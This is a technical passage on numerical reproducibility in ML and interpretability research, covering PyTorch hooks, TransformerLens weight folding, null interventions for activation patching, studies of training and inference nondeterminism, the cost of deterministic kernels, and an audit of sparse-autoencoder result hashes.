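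The hook changes the autograd graph but not the values. The documentation of Deepchecks, a library for testing models, reproduces PyTorch's explanation that the module receives a view of each input instead of the original tensor. According to the same documentation, editing inputs or outputs in place raises an error while the hook is active.

The dummy function can change the last bits of a gradient in the same way as the copied tensor in the P, Q and R example. In a layer normalisation written out as steps, autograd normally starts with the gradient from the residual stream and adds the gradients from the steps to it one at a time. With a backward hook on the module, it sums the gradients from the steps first, then adds the result to the gradient from the residual stream.

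If a module also has a forward hook, the position of the dummy function affects the gradient that a backward hook receives. *PyTorch hooks Part 2* places the dummy function before the forward hooks, while the source code as of November 2024 places it after them. Suppose a forward hook doubles the output, and the logit difference rises by 1 for every unit of the doubled value. A backward hook receives a gradient of 1 with the order in the source code, but would receive 2 with the order in *PyTorch hooks Part 2*.

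PyTorch has deprecated an older kind of backward hook that attaches to the last operation that produced the module's output. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, this hook gives the right gradients for a convolution but not for a linear layer. PyTorch selects the operation after the forward hooks have run, so a forward hook that patches the output can change which gradient the backward hook receives.

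The patching script avoids the dummy function by calling `torch.autograd.grad` on the activation itself. It could instead register a hook on the tensor with `Tensor.register_hook`, but if the script later edits that tensor in place, the hook still receives the gradient with respect to its value before the edit.

### Two designs of TransformerLens

HookedTransformer, the older model class in TransformerLens, has its own implementation of each supported architecture. By default it also rewrites the weights when it loads a model. One of these changes folds the scale and bias of layer normalisation into the next linear layer:

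W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W · diag(γ)) n + (Wβ + b)

Here n is the normalised vector, γ and β are the scale and bias of the normalisation, W and b are the weights and bias of the next layer, and ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. The two sides are algebraically equal but round differently. With n = 1.5, γ = W = 1.0078125, no biases, and rounding to bfloat16 after each multiplication, the original order gives 1.53125 and the folded weights give 1.5234375. The exact product is about 1.5235, so folding is more accurate in this case.

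HookedTransformer also subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream. In exact arithmetic this doesn't change the model's output, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean anyway. HookedTransformer moves the bias of the attention values to a later step too. The attention weights at each position sum to 1, so adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the result. Moving the bias preserves the results only up to rounding, although TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes the change as having the "same numerics".

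TransformerLens 3 introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps the original Hugging Face model and adds hooks to it. The project's stated reasons for the change include the difficulty of maintaining the old design, in which any divergence from Hugging Face's version could introduce bugs. The bridge does not change the weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which makes the same changes as HookedTransformer. With `no_processing=True`, this call provides the old hook names but keeps the original weights. The same hook name can therefore refer to different values in two scripts, so a replication needs to record which mode the original study used.

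Compatibility mode changes the weights in place, and reloading the model is the only way to undo this. TransformerLens warns against calling it twice because the second call subtracts the means again. In exact arithmetic this would change nothing, since the means would already be zero, but rounding can leave them slightly off. Rerunning the notebook cell that turns on compatibility mode can therefore change the model slightly.

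Keeping the original model doesn't guarantee identical bits. TransformerLens accepts small differences between the bridge and Hugging Face, within the tolerances given above. HookedTransformer is deprecated and will be removed in the next major version, so researchers who want to reproduce older results exactly will need to keep an older release.

### Telling rounding from bugs

A small difference between two implementations can come from rounding or from a bug, such as a wrong constant in the normalisation. TransformerLens recommends running both in float64. The difference comes from rounding if it shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, and from a bug if it stays about the same size.

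The largest relative rounding error is 2⁻²⁴ in float32 and 2⁻⁵³ in float64, so switching from float32 to float64 should shrink rounding errors by a factor of about 2²⁹, or 500 million. A difference of 0.00003 would fall to roughly 10⁻¹³.

The developers also give rough thresholds based on experience with their own code. In float32 with eager attention, they regard a difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. In bfloat16, differences below 0.01 are normal, so a bug that causes a difference that small could go unnoticed without the float64 test. To locate a bug, they compare the two models block by block and look for the first difference.

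The test works well for comparing two implementations of the same formula. It can't detect a mistake that both share, such as a patch at the wrong token. It also doesn't show whether either implementation is deterministic.

In mixture-of-experts models, a small gating network scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token only to those with the highest scores. If two experts score 2.000 and 1.999, an error of 0.002 can send the token to a different expert, which may change the output much more than the original error did. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a half-precision test on Mixtral, a model of this kind, in which the errors in the logits, relative to the default model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The developers suggest leaving the weights unprocessed or using a higher precision. Either makes a switch less likely but can't exclude one when two scores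 are nearly tied.

### A test sequence for the GPT-2 experiment

A null intervention is one that should change nothing, such as patching an activation with its own value. It uses the same code as the real patch, so it can reveal side effects that a read-only hook would miss. The functions below follow the remedies above and assume a float32 model and a block that returns a single tensor.

```python
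store = {}

def same(a, b):                              # compares every bit
    a, b = a.detach(), b.detach()
    return torch.equal(a.view(torch.int32), b.view(torch.int32))

def read(module, args, output):
    store["act"] = output.detach().clone()   # own memory, no graph

def patch(source, pos):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        new = output.clone()                 # leaves output untouched
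        new[:, pos] = source[:, pos]
        return new
    return hook

def run(prompt, hook):
    handle = block.register_forward_hook(hook)
    try:
        return model(prompt)
    finally:
        handle.remove()                      # runs even after an error
```

The function `same` compares the numbers as integers because `torch.equal` treats 0 and −0 as equal, although their bits differ.

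The prompts have 14 tokens, and the changed name is the tenth. With the block set to the sixth one, a researcher can run these tests in order:

| Run | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| B without a hook, twice | Identical logits | Nondeterministic kernels or settings |
| B with the read-only hook | Same logits as B without a hook | An in-place edit or a different implementation |
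| B, tenth position patched with B's own activation | Same logits as B without a hook | Lower precision or a different batch size in storage |
| B, all 14 positions patched with A's activations | Same logits as A | Wrong layer or a stored reference that later code overwrote |
| B, tenth position patched with A's activation | Same logits as B at the first nine positions, different logits from the tenth on | Wrong position or an ignored hook |
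| B without a hook again | Same logits as in the first run | A hook that is still registered |

The fourth test works because everything after the sixth block depends only on that block's output. If A's activations replace that entire output, the remaining blocks must compute A's logits, and the patching effect is exactly 1. In the fifth test, the first nine positions can't change because each position in GPT-2 depends only on itself and earlier positions.

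Gradients need a separate comparison. The gradient at the output of the sixth block should be bitwise identical in the read-only run and the null intervention. Gradients in earlier blocks can differ without indicating an error, because the stored activation is detached and autograd can't backpropagate through the patched position to those blocks.

Some null interventions leave activations unchanged only in exact arithmetic. Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders often replace an activation x with its reconstruction d plus the error x − d, which should equal x. In bfloat16, if x is 0.10009765625 and d is 1, the error rounds to −0.8984375 and the sum is 0.1015625. Such an intervention can fail the bitwise test even though the code is correct. The remaining difference is how much the method itself disturbs the model.

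The fifth test also checks that the intervention changed something, because an intervention that does nothing passes every equality test. If the software adds a start-of-text token, the tenth position contains the comma before the name. The comma has the same activation in both prompts, so patching it has an effect of exactly 0. Comparing the old and new activations before interpreting the result would reveal the mistake.

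### The null-replay floor

On a shared server, or with nondeterministic kernels, a null intervention may change the logits by a different amount each time. For such cases, Mahale proposes a rule against reporting any effect smaller than the null-replay floor, which is the variation measured when a run is repeated without changing anything.

Mahale formulates the rule for AI agents, whose decisions come from a sequence of model calls, document retrievals and tool calls. It also makes sense for activation patching, with the null intervention as the replay. If 100 null interventions change the logit difference by at most 0.003, an effect of 0.002 is too small to report, while one of 0.4 is well above that maximum. The maximum tends to grow with the number of null interventions, so the researcher should choose that number in advance and report it.

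Mahale pre-registered an experiment that uses the rule but could not run it, because the experiment needed access to a live system. The plan also excludes decisions that null replays reproduce too rarely, and requires the researcher to report how many were excluded. There is no evidence yet on how high the floor would be or how many results the rule would exclude.

If an experiment is bitwise reproducible, its floor is 0 and the rule excludes nothing. An effect of 10⁻⁶ is repeatable, but it may consist entirely of rounding differences caused by the patch. The researcher still needs a separate standard for which effects are large enough to matter.

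An effect of exactly 0 doesn't prove that a component is inactive either. Mahale gives an example where the output is y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃, and a₁ and a₃ are each 0 or 1. In 90% of runs a₃ copies a₁, and in the rest it takes the opposite value. When the values are opposite, y is always 0.5, so changing a₁ has no total effect. But a₁ still influences the output directly, because changing it while holding a₃ fixed would change y. In a simulation of 20,000 runs, a₃ took the opposite value in 9.74%.

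Later layers of a network can offset a patch in a similar way. In GPT-2 they would rarely cancel it to the last bit, so an effect of exactly 0 more likely means that the patch never took place or replaced an activation with an identical one. Mahale treats the corresponding case for agents, in which a redrawn action always equals the original, as a missing measurement.

### Saving and restoring the training state

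Measurements during training can affect everything that follows, because each update builds on the last. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) studied how the order of the training examples affects a small transformer that learns addition modulo 9,973. One measurement involved training the model for three extra epochs, with the examples in other random orders, to estimate the part of the gradient that doesn't depend on order. This extra training changes the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the state of the random number generators.

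The framework keeps such measurements separate by copying the entire training state before each one and restoring it before training resumes. According to LeDoux, reruns should match bit for bit in exactly the same environment, but only statistically on other hardware.

Restoring the weights alone would not return the model to its earlier state. Batch normalisation, for example, updates its running mean and variance whenever it processes data in training mode, even if the script computes no gradients. The `state_dict`, PyTorch's usual way of saving a model, includes these two values but leaves out buffers marked as non-persistent. It also leaves out forward hooks, so a hook from the measurement stays active after the script restores the weights.

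Comparing the final weights of runs with and without measurements would test whether the restoration is complete. LeDoux's two runs with seed 199 could be used for this test, since one took all measurements and the other recorded only test accuracy. In the GPT-2 experiment the weights never change, so with the model in evaluation mode, a script needs only to restore the random generators and remove its hooks.

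## How far results move when only the numerics change

Restoring the complete training state is worthwhile only if tiny numerical differences can change the trained network. Researchers test this by rerunning an experiment with the same design, varying only the seeds, hardware, software or kernels, and recording how much the results change.

### Changing one bit of one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with every source of randomness fixed. They then repeated the training after changing one first-layer weight by a single bit, about the smallest change possible (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313).

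After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three, but when training ended after 500 epochs, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%.

Similar accuracies can hide different networks. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of variation and counted how often two of them classified a test image differently:

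| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random crops and flips of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Nondeterministic cuDNN kernels | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of the above | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of the images can disagree on at most 20%, so disagreement on 10.6% is a lot. The size of the original disturbance hardly mattered. In one test, cuDNN's nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%, yet it led to as much variation between trained networks as redrawing all the initial weights. Fixing the seed while leaving nondeterministic kernels on therefore removes very little of that variation.

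Summers and Dinneen got similar results with a small language model and with a larger network on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs. The effect was weaker on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify almost perfectly. Two networks disagreed on 0.30% of its images after one-bit changes and on 0.56% when all the usual sources varied.

### Noise from kernels, hardware and software

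Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, ran a similar comparison in TensorFlow on several kinds of GPU and on Google's TPUs. They varied only the seeds, only the order of additions in the kernels, or both. They usually trained ten networks per condition, but five for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ResNet-50's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points when only the seeds varied and 0.05 when only the order of additions did. Two networks gave different predictions for 14.89% of images in the first case and 14.68% in the second.

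Zhuang and colleagues isolated the effect of addition order using TPUs, which are deterministic. With fixed seeds, accuracy did not vary between runs. They then put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch and changed only the order of the images within it. In exact arithmetic every run would give the same network, but the predictions differed between runs.

Zhuang and colleagues also found that accuracy on individual classes varied much more than overall accuracy. For ResNet-18, the largest standard deviation for any class was 4 times the overall one on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100, which they take as a warning about safety and fairness. But part of the difference arises because each class has fewer images than the full test set. If the results for individual images varied independently, a typical class's standard deviation would already be about √10 ≈ 3.2 times the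 overall one with ten classes and √100 = 10 times with a hundred, and the largest would be higher still. The ratios therefore exaggerate how sensitive particular classes are, though a user who cares about one class is still affected by all of the variation in its accuracy.

The design of the network also affects how much results vary. Adding batch normalisation to a small network cut the standard deviation of its accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 percentage points.

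In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) ran three experiments five times each in every combination of 13 hardware and 4 software environments, for a total of 780 results. Changing the environment alone produced an accuracy range of more than 6%.

This number is far larger than the standard deviations above partly because it is a range, which measures the distance between extremes and tends to grow with the number of environments. If 52 environments gave normally distributed accuracies, a range of 6 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.3, still more than the other two studies found for most of their networks. Coakley and colleagues recommend repeating experiments in several environments. Pinning one environment can't replace this, because it makes a result repeatable without showing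 how different it would be elsewhere.

### Why a last-bit difference grows in training

A forward pass has a fixed and fairly small number of layers. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) uses a standard formula for how a small difference changes on the way through them:

‖δ_L‖ ≈ ‖δ₀‖ · e^(λL)

Here δ₀ is the initial difference, δ_L is the difference after L layers, and λ is the average growth rate per layer. The difference grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative.

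*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this growth in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by running the same texts at different batch sizes and number formats and comparing the activations. The relative difference grew by a median factor of 1.01 per block, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.01. Over the 36 blocks of Qwen3-8B, that multiplies a difference by about 1.4. A likely reason for the slow growth is that the residual stream carries each vector forward and each block only adds to it.

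Training feeds its results back into itself thousands of times. Each step changes the weights θ by

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η · g(θ_t)

where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If two runs differ by a small amount δ_t in a direction where the loss has curvature h, then after the next step they differ by about

δ_(t+1) ≈ (1 − ηh) · δ_t

The difference shrinks if the curvature h is between 0 and 2/η. It grows if h is negative, meaning the loss curves downward, or if h is above 2/η. If it grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, the same as Khatri's factor per block, it is 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps and over 400 million times as large after 2,000. The latter is more than enough to make a last-bit difference in a float32 weight as large as the weight itself. The approximation holds only for small differences, so the growth must eventually level off.

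Linear models are a good check on this explanation because their loss never curves downward, so a small difference can't grow if the learning rate is suitable. When Summers and Dinneen trained linear models with one-bit changes, no test predictions changed. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy from 0 to 0.28 points.

### How fast two training runs separate

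Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated when in training the sensitivity occurs. They trained a network up to some step, made two copies, disturbed one of them slightly, and trained both to the end with identical data order and deterministic computation. They compared the final weights θ and θ′ by the loss barrier between them:

barrier = max over α of [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′) ]

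Here ℓ is the training loss and α runs from 0 to 1. The barrier is high if the loss rises along the straight line between the two networks. A barrier of about zero means both networks ended up in the same valley of the loss.

For a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, disturbing a single weight at the start of training reliably led to a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only disturbances of about 10% of the initial weights' scale had any effect. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks as closely as possible didn't remove the barriers, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their neurons.

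This seems to contradict Summers and Dinneen, who found that accuracy varied nearly as much when they switched nondeterminism on only after 50 of the 500 epochs. However, Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one disturbance. The experiments also measured different things. Two networks in the same valley can classify individual images differently, so their accuracies can vary without any barrier between them.

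Researchers also disagree about how the differences grow. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports that small fully connected networks separate exponentially for about 30 epochs, at a rate that depends on the learning rate. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth over training. Their curves for disturbances of different sizes nearly coincided, which may mean that any exponential phase ended very early. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that its network learned fastest at learning rates in a range with strong instability. Lowering the learning rate to make training more stable may therefore also make it slower.

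Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, is usually more stable than training from scratch. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT, the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers on two of the tasks. Stability can also depend strongly on the learning rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to recognise unsafe prompts using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Across 15 seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.99 points at their planned learning rate and 0.65 at a quarter of that rate.

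Instability can also determine whether a run succeeds. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four language-model runs that differed only by seed, in which the loss diverged in two but not the others. With clean training data, none of 20 seeds led to divergence at any of the model sizes tested. The experiment varied seeds, so it doesn't establish that changing the kernel could also make a run diverge, although the one-bit results make this plausible.

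### One trained network on 75 platforms

The remaining experiments keep the weights fixed and vary how a machine runs the model. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran trained image networks in TensorFlow on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory. The same network and input produced up to 26 different output vectors.

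Each of the 64 CPU platforms always repeated its own results, but together they produced between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the model. The main cause was the processors' vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once and so affect the order of addition. Using more cores sometimes removed differences, because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions. For example, nine processor types gave five different outputs with two cores each, but only three with 16 cores each.

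No two of the 11 GPU platforms produced the same outputs, and 39 of 99 GPU outputs also varied between runs on the same platform. The variation between runs came from timing convolution algorithms to choose the fastest, which PyTorch users can turn off with `cudnn.benchmark = False`. On one NVIDIA P100, 33 runs used six sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

The predicted class rarely changed, so most of these differences would not have shown up in test-set accuracy. Schlögl and colleagues had to compare the outputs bit by bit to find them.

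### Batch size, GPU count and GPU type

Unlike an image classifier, which makes a single decision, a language model adds each chosen token to its input, so a changed choice affects everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four models in 12 configurations: two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The models always picked the most likely token, so without rounding, all 12 of a model's answers to a question would have been the same.

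The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a test of 30 competition problems. Float16 has 10 mantissa bits, three more than bfloat16.

| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 (points) | Accuracy, float16 | Accuracy, float32 | Answer length, bfloat16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
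| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The two DeepSeek models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives a small difference more chances to change the text. In one example, the words "know" and "have" had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one configuration, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The model output "know" in the first configuration and "have" in the second.

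Yuan and colleagues describe the largest effect as a variation of up to 9% in accuracy, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) repeats it as a difference of up to nine percentage points. But the 9.15 is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must be larger. With 12 values, the gap is at least 17.5 points, or at least six problems on this test.

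But 30 problems make a very small test. On MATH500, with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in bfloat16 and 0.12 in float32. The text of over 90% of the answers still differed between configurations in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. Many of the changed texts must have led to the same final answer, or the gains and losses cancelled out.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the probabilities of the chosen tokens tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. They suggested reasons for each pattern but didn't test them.

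Averaging accuracy over many randomly sampled answers doesn't entirely remove the variation between configurations. For the Qwen-based DeepSeek model on AIME'24 in bfloat16, average accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.37 with 64. In float32 with 64 answers, it was 0.74. Yuan and colleagues attribute the higher float32 figure to the small test, so with 64 answers per problem, sampling noise probably outweighs rounding.

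Running everything in float32 takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues propose a less demanding alternative, LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each to float32 just before the multiplication that uses it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full float32, and under 3.4% of answers differed between configurations. It makes changed tokens rare but can't guarantee identical bits, because it doesn't keep the order of addition constant. Batch-invariant kernels can guarantee identical bits, but only on one kind of machine.

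### From activations to probe verdicts

Khatri's experiment is the closest to interpretability research because he measured residual stream activations as well as text. He turned on PyTorch's strict mode and compared batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved an activation by about 1% of its length for the two larger models. For Gemma-3-4B the change was 0.49%, slightly more than from switching float32 to bfloat16. Float16 reduced the movement to about an eighth, as expected from its three extra mantissa bits. In float32, at least 99.9% of the two larger models' prompt activations were bitwise identical across batch sizes.

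Khatri then trained 768 probes, small classifiers that use the activations to predict either whether a film review is positive or whether a message is spam. He ran each probe on the activations from one configuration and then another, and counted how many predictions changed. At the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of predictions changed. When he changed only the batch size in float32, none of the 201,960 predictions changed.

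The numbers were higher for text that the model generated itself. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of the verdicts changed, nearly all of them in cases where the two runs had produced different text. In those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched. A researcher who studies generated text can therefore remove most of the variation by saving the text once and running every configuration on it.

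Overall accuracy at the same token moved by only 0.31 points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example.

The probes were also more stable than the model's output. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered 0.14% of the probe classifications on prompts, but 2.1% of the first generated tokens. This is likely because a probe for an easy two-way question usually has a wide margin, while the top two of about 100,000 tokens are often nearly tied. Analyses that depend on close comparisons are also more sensitive to numerical changes. When Khatri listed the ten nearest neighbours of each prompt activation, about 5% of the overlap between the lists disappeared in bfloat16. His tasks were easy and his batches small, so harder questions and busy servers could produce more changes.

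### What deterministic training costs

Alderete and colleagues report that PyTorch's deterministic mode made their fine-tuning bitwise reproducible "at no cost at this scale". The scale was a 400-million-parameter model, trained in float32 with batches of 16 on one consumer GPU, an RTX 4090. But the deterministic runs diverged from the default runs in the first steps.

The earlier results would lead one to expect this, because the deterministic kernels round differently and training magnifies the difference. Neither path is more correct. A researcher can't turn on deterministic mode afterwards to verify an old result bit for bit, and comparing a deterministic run with a default one at the same seed is somewhat like comparing two seeds. Alderete and colleagues ran their main experiment with the default kernels, so they promise only that a rerun will give a similar distribution of results.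 One such rerun, of a fully fine-tuned model, reproduced the original log-probabilities exactly on every test example, but this doesn't guarantee that other reruns will match.

Other measurements of the cost vary enormously:

| Measured by | What became deterministic | Time relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Alderete and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a 400-million-parameter language model | No added cost |
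| Summers and Dinneen | cuDNN kernels for image networks | About 1.15× |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Ten image networks on a V100 | 1.01× to 1.85× |
| Zhuang and colleagues | A six-layer network with 7 × 7 filters | 1.96× (T4), 2.41× (V100), 7.46× (P100) |

In the slowest case Zhuang and colleagues measured, the deterministic version took about seven and a half times as long as the default. They describe this as an overhead of "up to 746%", but their scale sets the default at 100%, so the increase is 646%. This result comes from the oldest GPU they tested and a network with unusually large filters. On the V100, MobileNet, a network designed for phones, took only 1% longer.

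These differences make sense if the slowdown depends on how much time a model spends in operations whose deterministic version is slow. For language models, the backward pass of attention is a common example. *DASH* (2026) reports that making this pass deterministic in FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, can cut its throughput by 37.9%, so that it takes 1.6 times as long. Throughput falls because cores have to wait for their turn to add. *DASH* schedules the additions to reduce this waiting, which makes the pass up to 1.28 times as fast as the baseline.

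Replacing only the operation that causes the problem can also help. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), the baseline network had one nondeterministic operation, the gradient of a pooling layer. A custom deterministic version added about 1% to the training time. The researchers cite a 20% to 30% slowdown for PyTorch's global deterministic setting, but they took that figure from another source and did not measure it on their own network.

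Getting the same bits on different hardware is harder, but recent systems manage it with less overhead than one might expect. *CertiSum* (2026) trains in a 4-bit format and keeps the training state identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, even when the number of GPUs changes. It is often faster than training in bfloat16, though some of that speed comes from the smaller format. Donaghy and colleagues provide a tool for recomputing any step of their language model's pretraining on ordinary hardware, including CPUs and Apple's chips.

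### How much noise a patching effect can inherit

None of these experiments measured an activation patching effect, and the size of the noise in accuracy or activations doesn't determine the noise in such an effect. In the GPT-2 experiment, the effect is a ratio calculated from the logit differences (LD) of A, B and the patched run, with LD(A) − LD(B) as the denominator.

Suppose that numerical differences can shift each of the three logit differences by up to ε. If the effect is between 0 and 1, it can then shift by up to about

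2ε / |LD of A − LD of B|

With ε = 0.01 and a denominator of 5, rounding changes the effect by at most 0.004, which is small compared with an effect of 0.4. If the model's outputs on the two prompts are so similar that the denominator is only 0.1, the same rounding could change the effect by about 0.2, so the choice of prompts can influence the size of the change more than the choice of hardware does.

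Whether a numerical shift changes a conclusion also depends on the kind of claim. A shift of 0.004 would not affect the claim that a patch restores about half of the behaviour, but it might overturn the claim that the sixth block has the largest effect if the seventh is only 0.002 behind. If a study trains its own sparse autoencoder, its results are also affected by the instability of training, which can be far larger than the rounding in a forward pass.

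A researcher can measure how sensitive a patching result is to numerics by repeating the experiment at several batch sizes, or in both bfloat16 and float32, and comparing the effects prompt by prompt. If the study trains a component, the test should include retraining it with different kernels or seeds. A rerun with identical settings can't replace this test, because a deterministic setup returns the same bits however sensitive the result is.

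## Reruns and hashes in interpretability studies

Some researchers rerun their own studies and publish what changed. These reports can show that a problem occurs in real work and how someone traced it, but not how common it is. Researchers who check may write more careful code than average, or they may have started checking because something already looked wrong. A study may also never be published if its rerun goes badly enough. Estimating how often interpretability results can be reproduced would require rerunning a random sample of published studies.

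### What a sparse autoencoder does

The most detailed account comes from Bal, who audited sparse autoencoders. A neural network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. It approximates an activation h as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction called an atom, b is a constant vector, and most of the numbers fⱼ are zero. An encoder computes a score for each atom from h. In the TopK version, it keeps the k highest scores, replaces any negative ones among them with zero, and sets all the remaining fⱼ to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms until ĥ is close to h. Researchers hope each atom will then correspond to one feature.

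Bal tested this on a toy network with known features. The network squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions, and it learns to represent 22 of them well and drop the other 10. Bal trained two autoencoders with 128 atoms each on its activations, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately degraded one with k = 13. For each feature, the audit finds the atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it and applies the recovery threshold of 0.90. It then runs 500 inputs that contain only that feature. The match is inert if the atom never becomes active on those inputs.

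Even a near-perfect match between an atom and a feature can be inert. Two features sometimes point in opposite directions, and the autoencoder learns one atom for both. Inputs with the feature that points the same way as the atom get a positive score, but inputs with the opposite feature get a negative score, which the encoder sets to zero, making that feature's match inert. On Linux, this explained every inert match among the recovered features of both autoencoders.

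### Three causes of mismatched hashes

The audit retrains both autoencoders in about three minutes on a CPU and writes the results to files. It then computes each file's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint of its contents. A researcher can safely treat two files with the same hash as identical, but different hashes don't show whether the files differ in one digit or everywhere.

In the first comparison, two consecutive runs with the same seeds, one thread and PyTorch's strict mode gave the same scientific results but different hashes. The hashes differed because the result file included a `runtime_seconds` field, and the runs took slightly different times. Bal removed the field from the hashed file and kept it in the readable summary.

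The hashes also varied between runs on the project's continuous integration service, which reruns the code after every change. Bal had limited each operation to one thread, but had not limited how many operations could run at once. The optimiser, Adam, was still processing many tensors together, which is its default. Bal turned this option off, allowed only one operation at a time, and set several environment variables for the mathematics libraries and for Python's string hashes. After that, three independent runs of the same code gave identical hashes.

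Bal reports these changes together, so it is unclear which one solved the problem. The unpinned threads are a more likely cause than the optimiser's default option, because two runs that both use the default could still agree. Differences between the service's machines are another possible cause.

The remaining mismatch arose because Bal generated the reference hashes on Windows, where PyTorch's build rounds differently from the Linux build. Bal concludes that byte-exact reproduction across platforms is "unavailable, by construction". This is right for the standard PyTorch packages but too strong as a general rule, since RepDL is designed to produce the same bits on different processors.

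### From 18 and 3 to 19 and 4

The degraded autoencoder recovered 18 features on Linux, of which 3 were inert. On Windows it recovered one more feature, which was also inert, so the inert share of the recovered features rose from 17% to 21%. The good autoencoder's counts did not change.

Bal attributes the change to the feature being close to two cut-offs, the similarity threshold of 0.90 and the limit of 13 active atoms. An atom with the thirteenth-highest score in one run and the fourteenth-highest in another is active only in the first, however small the difference in score.

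The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Bal gives the feature's similarity as 0.924, and a last-bit difference can't by itself move it below 0.90. Each platform trains its own autoencoder, so a rounding difference could have grown during training. But a drop that large would not fit with the continuous measures, which agree to four decimals on the two platforms.

The counts had changed much more when Bal first switched to the deterministic pipeline. In the original runs, the degraded autoencoder recovered 11% of the 22 features, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across three seeds. In the deterministic run, it recovered 82% (18 of 22). Bal attributes the change to the new pipeline converging to different weights. The jump is so much larger than the variation between seeds that something besides rounding probably changed.

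### Identical bytes in one environment, tolerances elsewhere

Because of these failures, Bal promises identical files only in one pinned Linux environment and allows small tolerances elsewhere, as mentioned earlier. The integration service checks the hashes after every change, and only it may generate the reference hashes, so nobody can replace them with hashes from the wrong kind of machine. On other platforms, the relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ lets a similarity of 0.924 change by about 0.00009, and only the degraded autoencoder's counts may differ by one.

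Bal also tests that the checks can fail. The hash check must reject a file if a single number in it changes, and must name that file. The tolerance check must reject a count that is off by two and a continuous number that is off by 1%. Without such tests, a faulty comparison that accepts everything would look like perfect reproducibility.

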